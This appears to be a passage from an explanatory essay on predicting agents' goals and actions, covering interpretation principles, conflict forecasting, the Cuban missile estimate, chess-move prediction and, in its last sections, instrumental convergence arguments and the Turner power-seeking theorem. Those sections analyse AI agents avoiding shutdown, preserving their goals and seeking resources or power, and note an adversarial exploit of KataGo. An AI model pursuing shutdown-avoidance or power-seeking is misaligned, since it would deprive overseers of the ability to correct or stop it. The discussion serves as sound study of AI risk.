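The American philosopher Donald Davidson made one such assumption central to his work. His principle of charity is that we should interpret other people as having mostly true beliefs and reasoning fairly well. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines watching a ketch sail past while a companion admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" for what we call a ketch.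 If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, we conclude that he uses the word differently.

Davidson thought we have no alternative to charity. If we decided that nearly everything our companion believed about boats was false, we would no longer have any reason to think his beliefs were about boats.

Charity helps with the bottles because it lets us fill in one of the two unknowns. If the left bottle is clearly and accurately labelled "water", we assume that the woman believes the label. Her choice then shows that she wants water. Charity also rules out the fully anti-rational agent.

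The principle of charity is weak because people are often wrong in predictable ways. Suppose a man waits at a bus stop an hour after the last bus has gone. He more likely hasn't seen the new timetable, but if we assume his beliefs are true, we have to say that he knows no bus is coming and has some other reason to stand there. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, which is to attribute to others the beliefs and desires we would probably have in their position, including the mistakes. This works better for the man at the bus stop, but it depends even more on the agent being like us.

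### Watching the agent in varied situations

Another remedy is to offer the agent different choices. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to measure someone's beliefs and desires together by offering them bets.

Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee. We offer him two bets on a coin. With the first he gets tea if it lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, and with the second he gets the reverse. If he doesn't mind which bet he has, and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, he must think heads and tails are equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure his tastes. If he is indifferent between cocoa and a coin toss between tea and coffee, he values cocoa halfway between the two.

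Further choices fill in the rest of the scale. Suppose tea is worth 1 to him, coffee 0 and milk 0.75. If he would be equally happy with milk or a bet that gives him tea if it rains tomorrow and coffee if it doesn't, he thinks there is a 75% chance of rain.

Ramsey's method assumes that a man's tastes stay the same and that he always chooses whatever has the highest expected value. A man who preferred coffee to tea but always chose the bet he liked least would make the same choices as a rational man who preferred tea to coffee. We would measure his beliefs correctly but wrongly infer that he preferred tea.

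Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method for inferring goals from behaviour, has the same limit. If the agent always acts optimally, researchers can often narrow down its goals by observing it in enough different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments won't necessarily help if the agent may be irrational.

### Knowing how the agent goes wrong

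Researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent chooses better options more often, but not always. A common formula is:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, V(a) is the value of that action to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. The sum covers all the available actions. Suppose a woman can eat at a vegetarian café, which is worth 1 to her, or at a doughnut shop, which is worth 0. If β is 2, she will choose the café about 88% of the time. (If β is −2 and the values are −1 and 0, she will also choose it 88% of the time. The reversed goal is still there.)

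The formula treats mistakes as random, so it leads to bad inferences when they are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans et al., 2015) considers someone who would rather eat healthily but gives in when she passes a doughnut shop. Suppose she gives in ten days running. With the values above, the chance of ten random slips in a row is less than one in a billion, so an observer using the formula would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. He would then expect her to choose doughnuts when ordering lunch a day ahead, but she would order a salad because she would not be facing the temptation.

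Evans and colleagues included temptation as a possible cause in their program, so it could infer from a long detour around the doughnut shop that the woman had foreseen the temptation and wanted to avoid it. But the researchers had to know about this kind of weakness before they could include it.

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals and beliefs in roughly this way. They showed people short animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. There were three kinds of truck, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking places, and a building hid one of the places from him at first. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck to look behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most of us would say he had hoped to find the Mexican truck, though it never appears.

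Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each kind of truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The researchers then calculated the same ratings with Bayes's theorem, assuming that he planned sensibly based on what he could see. The correlation between the calculated and human ratings was 0.90 for his desires and 0.76 for his beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simpler model, in which he always knew where the trucks were, did worse.

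These figures show that people reason much like the model, but not that they judge one another accurately. The student was an on-screen character with no real desires, so people's judgments couldn't be checked against the truth. To measure accuracy, researchers need to ask people to forecast decisions that somebody actually made.

### Forecasting decisions in real conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, did this with disputes whose outcomes he knew, building on earlier work by Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who studied irrational agents). They gave people a description of a real conflict up to the point of decision, usually with the names disguised, and a list of possible decisions. Some people read the description and chose the most likely decision. Others played the people involved and argued until they reached a decision, which the researchers counted as the forecast.

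Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared these methods with the forecasts of game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people should act when the result depends on what others do. He wrote to 558 of them, and 21 made forecasts. Across six conflicts, weighted equally, guessing would have been right 27% of the time. People using their own judgement were right in 28% of 207 forecasts, the game theorists in 37% of 99, and the role-players in 64% of 158.

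The game theorists owed their lead to one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug. They predicted its decision correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-players. This was also the only case in which the two sides didn't meet, so the directors could pursue the company's interests without having to respond to anyone.

Some readers suggested that the other conflicts had been unsuitable for game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had written about and left out the one involving the drug company. The table combines the old and new forecasts for all eight conflicts.

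| Conflict | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Students playing roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
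| Managers disagree about a steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Green also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing students, but the students were more accurate. More experienced game theorists were no better than beginners, and those who spent longer on a problem did no better either.

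The artists' dispute shows how badly readers can misjudge people. Only three of sixty students predicted that the government would give in to the artists, whereas about ten would have been right by guessing.

Game theorists might know too little about strikes or takeovers, so Green and Armstrong also tried specialists in conflicts. *The Ombudsman* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. When relying on their own judgement, the experts did little better than the novices.

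People are often advised to imagine themselves in the other person's position. *Role Thinking* tested this on nine conflicts. The researchers asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think through how each party would see the situation. The experts' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the students' 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

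So the interaction seems to be what helps. A reader has to work out what the nurses will demand, how the managers will respond, what the nurses will make of the response, and so on. They can go wrong at every stage. Role-players don't have to work any of this out, because another person is there to refuse the offer or lose patience.

These results call for caution because eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green wrote several of the descriptions after learning what had happened, so he may have included hints without meaning to. But the game theorists read the same descriptions, and role-playing did better than they did in all eight cases. A manager who ran several role-plays of each conflict and combined the results would have forecast seven of the eight correctly.

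However, managers may not believe the result. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the parts of their competitors in a new market, but ignored the resulting behaviour because it was so unlike what they thought sensible. One of them later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted how the market would behave.

Role-play also relies on an assumption much like Grandy's, that the players will react as the real parties would. Students could stand in for nurses and Syrian officials because all of them were human. Students' reactions would be a doubtful guide to an agent that doesn't get angry or tired, or doesn't care about losing face.

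### What American analysts expected in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were delivering large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September, American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The estimate, the United States Intelligence Board's *SNIE 85 3 62 on Soviet Buildup* (1962), recognises that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by basing medium-range nuclear missiles there. But the agencies judged that this would be incompatible with past Soviet practice. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

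Kent (1964), who headed the board that drafted the estimate, explained the mistake in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He said his analysts had no direct evidence of a decision to send missiles, so they reasoned from Soviet habits. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises. Americans were furious about having a Communist government in Cuba and would probably react strongly to missiles. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders knew this and concluded that they would not take the risk.

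The analysts correctly predicted how Americans would react, but they wrongly assumed that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, foresaw this reaction too. They were charitable in Davidson's sense, because they attributed a true belief to him and expected him to act sensibly on it. Kent writes that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on this belief. Suppose Moscow valued keeping missiles in Cuba at 1, not sending them at 0, and trying and failing at −3. Sending them would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 75%. If failure were valued at −0.02 instead, a 2% chance would be enough.

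| Explanation | Cost of failure | Chance of success, in Moscow's view | Sends missiles? | Keeps them there if that chance falls to 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts' view | 3 | 20% | No | Would not have sent them |
| Moscow misread the Americans | 3 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Moscow hardly minded failing | 0.02 | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The missiles ruled out the first explanation but fitted both of the others. As with the two bottles, the agent's response to new information helped distinguish between them. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. This favours the view that Khrushchev had misread the Americans, which is also Kent's interpretation.

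Kent may have been too quick to call the decision a mistake. In return for removing the missiles, Khrushchev got a promise that the United States wouldn't invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. If he mainly wanted to protect Castro, he got much of what he wanted. The analysts would then have been right about his goal and wrong only about how he would pursue it.

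Intelligence analysts call attributing one's own values to a foreign agent the "mirror image fallacy". Lane accuses the founders of SETI of this because they expected aliens to set up a welcoming beacon. Critics said much the same about the Cuba estimate, which annoyed Kent. He replied that seeing the world through the other man's eyes is the first rule of the job, and that his Soviet experts had tried to do so. But trying to take another's viewpoint doesn't ensure success, as the naval postgraduates found, and Kent's experts still saw Khrushchev's situation as it looked from Washington.

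Kent had no faith in role-playing. He describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staffed partly by former Communists. Its members soon produced perfect Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. In his account, the group played only the Soviet side, whereas Green's role-players had opponents in the room. Kent's example therefore doesn't show what would have happened if another group had played the White House.

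John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that missiles were coming. He noticed that the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles and thought they must have something valuable to protect. A CIA cable, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, mentions that these weapons could soon hide developments in Cuba from American detection. McCone was right, but the anti-aircraft missiles were weak evidence, because Moscow would also have sent them if it had only wanted to defend Castro.

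An analyst who doesn't trust any theory of the enemy's goals can instead warn of everything the enemy is able to do. Kent rejected this approach because he thought policymakers would either stop listening to the warnings or be frightened into doing something disastrous. He preferred to assume that a foreign leader is sane, has to consult advisers, understands his country's traditional interests and is well informed. He says that forecasts based on these assumptions had been right in hundreds of cases, but he doesn't say how many had been wrong, or how many of the successes had only required predicting that a government would carry on as before.

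### Models trained on human choices

If the aim is only to forecast, it may be possible to skip goals and beliefs and learn directly from many past choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. The data included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

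The researchers held out a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted each participant's choices from their earlier ones. On average (geometric mean), Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

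Centaur also predicted choices well in a modified version of one of its training experiments. In the original, people chose between spaceships to look for treasure on distant planets, and the modified version replaced the spaceships with flying carpets. Akaash Kolluri and colleagues reported a similar result in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). They trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For new studies, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the pattern of human answers than the same model's predictions before this training.

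Critics doubt that Centaur's success shows how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Someone who had seen only its good results on ordinary tasks would not have expected this.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it took part in experiments by itself, with each choice following from its own earlier ones. In the original test, Centaur always predicted a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, so it could recover after every mistake. A forecaster predicting how a long negotiation will end must likewise rely on their own predictions of the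 earlier moves, because those moves haven't happened yet.

In *National Science Open*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur understood the tasks. They replaced the instructions with an order to choose option A. A person who wanted to follow the instructions would have switched to A, but Centaur often kept choosing what people had chosen under the original instructions. This suggests that it was relying on other patterns in the text.

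After watching thousands of people drink from bottles labelled "water", we could forecast very well which bottle the woman would choose, without asking what anyone wanted. But if somebody told her that the bottle contained poison, our forecast would be right only if we had seen people in a similar situation or knew that she wanted water. With a newly discovered agent, we would not have thousands of earlier choices to learn from.

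## Predicting the result when the moves are unpredictable

Even if we know too little about an agent to predict its next action, we can sometimes predict where its actions will lead. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. If there are 20 junctions and each direction seems equally likely, his chance of guessing the whole route is about one in 3.5 billion. Yet he expects to reach the airport.

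He has to know three things to expect this:

- The friend wants him to catch his flight.
- The friend can plan a journey well enough to get him there.
- The friend knows the city well enough to find the way.

If he is 99% sure of each, he can be at least 97% sure of arriving, leaving aside accidents and traffic jams. He doesn't need a map, or even need to know where in the city they are starting. He would be just as confident of reaching the airport if the friend lived somewhere else, though every turn might be different.

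### Deep Blue and Vinge's principle

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Its programmers knew it would try to win, because they had designed it to look for winning moves, but they couldn't say in advance what those moves would be. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI, explains why. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted.

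Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that nobody could write it. An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The rule doesn't cover noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly. Even a superhuman player could only draw with someone who has.

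A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than 1,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. Vinge's principle is therefore about what a forecaster can work out in the time available. The same qualification applies to Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which presents unpredictability as an impossibility result.

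Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their moves apart, so for either player he could only predict the best move he can find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change the moves he predicts, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will win.

### Chess moves and chess results in numbers

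Chess ratings show how confident this expectation should be. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with an 800-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Winning 98 games in 100 and drawing the other two would also average 0.99, so the expected score is not necessarily the chance of winning.

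| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 46 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts the stronger player's moves correctly half the time. If the player makes 40 moves and the guesses are independent, the forecaster will get the whole sequence right about once in a trillion games. Someone who looked only at the two ratings and predicted a win for the stronger player would almost always be right.

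Being right half the time is a realistic assumption. A chess player has more than 30 legal moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). Researchers have trained a series of programs called Maia to predict which move a human will play, rather than which is best. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes each. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player had run short of time.

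The last column of the table is a rough calculation that treats all moves as equally hard to predict.

| Forecaster | Moves predicted correctly | Chance of predicting 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 30 moves | 3.3% | 1 in 10⁵⁹ |
| Maia | 51.6% | 1 in 310 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 1 in 230 billion |
| Allie, a rival program | 55.9% | 1 in 13 billion |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 1 in 5 billion |

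Knowing more than the current position makes moves easier to predict. *Otter* (2026) describes a program that predicted 47.6% of moves correctly from the position alone, and 55.2% in its full version, which also uses earlier moves and time. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 did much better when it was given the previous seven positions. They suggest that players form plans, so their earlier moves can help predict the next one.

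Some of the remaining uncertainty isn't Vingean. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that amateurs don't always make the same move when they face the same position again. Even a far stronger player couldn't predict all of these choices, and they don't suggest that the amateur has seen something the forecaster missed.

The effect of skill is easier to see among elite players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that Maia-3, which does not calculate ahead, correctly predicted 62.9% of moves by players rated between 2700 and 2800, but only 59.8% by those between 2900 and 3000. He then had a much stronger chess engine, Stockfish, evaluate the 16 moves Maia-3 ranked most likely, and trained another program to adjust Maia-3's forecast. Accuracy for blitz players rated above 3000 rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

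The engine's evaluations made the most difference when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. In those positions the player had seen something Maia-3 missed, just as Vinge's principle would lead us to expect. But even with the engine's help, the forecast was wrong about a third of the time, and at that rate it would get 40 moves in a row right only once in about 16 million games. (Carlson's highest rating band contained only 105 players, so the exact figures may not apply to others.)

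### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that a forecast of the result doesn't have to come from adding up forecasts of the moves.

Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you give every legal move a probability. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves by drawing at random from your probabilities. If you think there's a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30% of the time. In any position, your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

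A beginner might give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. These probabilities are well calibrated, because moves rated at 5% happen 5% of the time. But the RandomBlue based on them would move completely at random, and nearly anyone could beat it.

A stronger forecaster's RandomBlue would play better, but its mistakes would still add up over a game. Suppose that on each turn you assign 5% probability to moves that would lose the game, because you can't rule out that they are brilliant. Deep Blue hardly ever plays such a move. RandomBlue plays one about every 20 moves, so it has only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

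The difference is clearest after a surprising move. Suppose your opponent, Deep Blue, could give up its queen. You can't work out whether the sacrifice is sound, but you think there's a 1% chance that it wins and a 99% chance that it loses. If Deep Blue always gets such decisions right, it will make the sacrifice only if doing so wins, so you give the move a probability of 1%.

| Opponent | Chance that it gives up the queen | Chance that the sacrifice wins, once it has |
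|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1% | 100% |
| RandomBlue | 1% | 1% |

If Deep Blue gives up its queen, this is very bad news for you, because it has calculated that the sacrifice wins. The same move from RandomBlue is good news, because RandomBlue chose it at random. Its choice is no evidence that the sacrifice is sound, so there is still a 99% chance that it has lost its queen for nothing.

You can make the same forecast for both players only because you can't calculate every consequence of a move. If you could, you would know whether the sacrifice won, and would give Deep Blue's actual choice a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then copy Deep Blue and play just as well.

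### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

A process with unpredictable steps can have a predictable result even when no agent is aiming for that result. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, we can't predict any single toss, but there's a 99.9% chance of between 450 and 550 heads.

The coin's total follows from the probabilities of the individual tosses. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about a pinball machine. If we know how likely the ball is to bounce left or right off each bumper, we can work out that it will reach the bottom. But we couldn't work out whether Kasparov will win from our probabilities for each of his moves unless we also knew that he was trying to win.

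Another way to tell them apart is to interfere. If the first 100 tosses all come up tails, we expect about 450 heads in 1,000 instead of 500, because the later tosses don't make up for the earlier ones. If roadworks force Yudkowsky's friend to drive the wrong way for five minutes, we still expect them to reach the airport, because the friend will choose a new route. The friend may even drive away from the airport to reach a faster road, whereas a pinball won't roll up a ridge to reach a hole on the other side.

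Changing the starting point isn't always enough to test whether a process has a goal. As a commenter on *Meaning and Agency* observes, mountains of every shape wear down, though erosion has no goal. Adding an obstacle is a more revealing test. If someone covers a slope with concrete, the rain doesn't wear down the rest of the mountain faster to compensate.

Thermostats are a harder case. If we set one to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Like the driver, the thermostat produces the same result by varying what it does, but it can cope with only a few kinds of obstacle. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the heating will stay off while the rest of the room gets cold. A person who wanted to be warm would move the lamp. The more kinds of obstacle the result survives,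 the better evidence it is of an agent, especially if nobody had prepared for those obstacles.

Yudkowsky has suggested measuring how strongly an agent steers events by comparing the result with what we would otherwise expect. In the airport example, we might compare the friend with a driver who turns at random. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argues in *Meaning and Agency* that this comparison is artificial. We have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else we know, and we can only do that if we have already identified the friend as the agent.

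Demski proposes a test he calls endorsement, which doesn't need an imaginary random driver. In the simplest case, Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if learning his probability would lead her to adopt it:

P_Alice(X | Bob's probability for X is p) = p

For example, if Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't, she will accept his view of which side is up. Similarly, Alice sees Bob as an agent with a particular goal if, on learning what he chose, she would choose the same thing to achieve that goal. If you took over Deep Blue's side and knew which move it had chosen, you would play that move even if it gave up the queen, but you wouldn't play a move just because RandomBlue had chosen it.

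A reader objected that Alice could then recognise only agents at least as capable as herself. A chess master wouldn't copy a child's moves, but the child is still an agent. Demski replied that children often pursue their goals in ways that surprise adults, and that Alice can also judge the child from the viewpoint of someone who knows less or has less time to think. Choosing that viewpoint takes some judgement. Endorsement is a more straightforward test when we are deciding whether to rely on someone to produce a result, because we then compare their plan with our own.

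### When we can't predict the result either

A forecast of the result depends on the difference in strength between the two sides, not on how strong they both are. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero can both beat any human, so we can be nearly certain of the result when either plays against one. It's much harder to predict which will win when they play each other. Stockfish is usually the champion, but Monroe and colleagues report that after Leela adopted their new design, it won three tournaments that included Stockfish. A small advantage makes the result only slightly easier to predict. Fourteen months of work on Stockfish raised its rating by about 46 points, which gives the new version an expected score of only 0.57 against the old one.

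Chance can also hide a difference in skill. If the better player of a card game wins 52% of hands, a forecaster who backs that player for one hand will do hardly better than by tossing a coin. Over 1,001 hands, the better player has about a 90% chance of winning more than half. But some contests are too short for luck to even out. If the only road to the airport floods without warning one day in three, even a perfect driver will miss a third of the flights.

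An agent with uneven competence is easier to overestimate. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that considers options people find hard to think of but is less capable than they are overall. Its actions would be unpredictable without being good. Suppose a chess opponent sacrifices its queen whenever the sacrifice wins, but also does so by mistake in 1% of the cases where the sacrifice loses. The move is then about as likely to be a blunder as a winning combination.

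An agent can also be excellent at most of a task and have a weakness that its record doesn't show. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 out of 15 games of Go against a version of KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. Researchers had used another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses and found that it often failed to defend a large group of its stones when an opponent was slowly surrounding them. Pelrine learned to exploit this. Anyone relying on KataGo's results against other opponents would have confidently predicted that Pelrine would lose.

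The forecast is least accurate when we are wrong about the player's goal. Suppose a grandmother's rating is 800 points higher than her grandson's. If she wants to win, her expected score is 0.99, but if she wants him to win, it may be close to 0. A 10% chance that she is letting him win lowers it to about 0.89. Her skill doesn't prevent this error, because a strong player can also lose reliably on purpose.

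If we can't infer the goal from the agent's past behaviour, we can predict only those results that would serve many different goals.

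## Predicting from what most goals require

An airport worker who doesn't know where a traveller is going can still predict that the traveller will keep hold of her passport, because nearly every journey requires it. We can try to forecast what an unknown agent will do in the same way, by asking what would help it whatever its goal.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would further many different final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. An agent that wants paperclips will make more of them if it survives, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gets more metal, better technology and more knowledge. Much the same is true of an agent that wants to calculate the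 digits of π. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these instrumental goals.

Bostrom thought that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent AI could want nearly anything, but it would usually have a reason to acquire resources and remove threats, and it might see people as both. He suggested that the "default outcome" of creating such an AI would be an existential catastrophe.

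In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to collect resources on the way. To forecast what an agent will do, we need to know what it would gain, what it would give up and what else it could do.

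### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the argument into mathematics. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, like the positions in a video game. The agent's action in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. This model, called a Markov decision process, is standard in machine learning. A reward function again represents the agent's goal, here by giving each state a value. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always acts in the way that earns the most reward.

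Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. Assigning four different values to the four final states in every possible order gives 24 possible goals. Being off has the highest value in six of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so three-quarters of the goals give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. With 999 rooms, the share would be 99.9%.

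The theorem also covers environments with chance events, and agents that cycle through states instead of settling in one. Roughly, suppose the endings reachable through one option include a copy of those reachable through another. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function will favour the larger set of endings as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding the ghosts optimal, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

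Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a state's power by averaging, across many reward functions, how well an optimal agent could do from that state. Agents in their model often gain power by keeping their options open, but seeking power can also be a detour. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. This can happen because power is an average over many goals, and an agent needs only the best route to its own goal.

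The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. The agent must know which state it is in and act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. The result about shutdown applies to agents that value the distant future as much, or nearly as much, as the present. The environment also needs the right symmetry, so that one set of endings contains a copy of the other.

"Most" means most of the rearrangements, with each counted equally. But AI designers choose rewards for a purpose, so some goals are much more probable than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

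### Drawing an agent's goals at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose goals we draw at random. He gives each complete way the world could turn out a value for how well it would satisfy her. Before the draw, the expected value is the same for every world, and each world's actual value is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. Learning one world's value doesn't help us predict the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. She may care about which act she performs, since that is part of how the world turns out.

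If Sia's goals are random and she has a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even if one makes her rich and the other poor, because half of the random goals favour being poor.

If Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average of several random values, so it tends to be middling and is less often the highest. The table shows the size of this effect when she chooses between one uncertain act and two acts with certain results, assuming the values follow a bell curve.

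| Equally likely results of the uncertain act | Chance that Sia chooses it | Chance that she chooses each certain act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 36.8% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 37.4% |

Gallow proves that when there are three acts, the chance of choosing any one of them is at least 25%, so the chance of choosing the uncertain act can't be much lower than in the last row. He also doubts that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what she would choose after becoming far more intelligent, so improving her mind may leave more to chance than staying as she is.

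Sia is also more likely than not to preserve her goals in many situations. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with her old goals, *b* with her old goals, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, the chance that she will keep her goals is two-thirds.

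Finally, she tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of the next 99 days' prizes. There's a 1% chance that she wants today's prize most, so there's a 99% chance that she will wait.

This strong bias isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random goals, she is much more likely to start by playing than to take the safe option, because most possible plans begin with playing. This holds at least if she makes a complete plan at the beginning and sticks to it.

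It's therefore hard to say whether Sia would want to eliminate humanity. People might threaten her survival and so limit her future choices, but living with other agents might also give her more decisions to make. Even if she is more likely to attack people than to take up gardening, she may be unlikely to do either. Someone asked to choose a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim about catastrophe.

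### Replies to Gallow

Goals drawn this way are very strange. Sia might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate an otherwise identical one with 1,001. Most goals that people can describe are more orderly. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will want more of them in nearly every situation, so metal will usually be useful to it. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption when he expected aliens with orderly goals to need gears.

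If we assume this kind of order, we have more reason to expect an agent to seek resources. But then we are no longer completely ignorant of its goals, and Gallow could reasonably ask how we know they are orderly.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also draws goals at random, without favouring any outcome over another, and considers agents facing any finite series of choices and chance events. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a workshop lets its owner make things and a ship lets its owner travel. Neither provides everything the other does, so we can't say which an unknown agent would choose.

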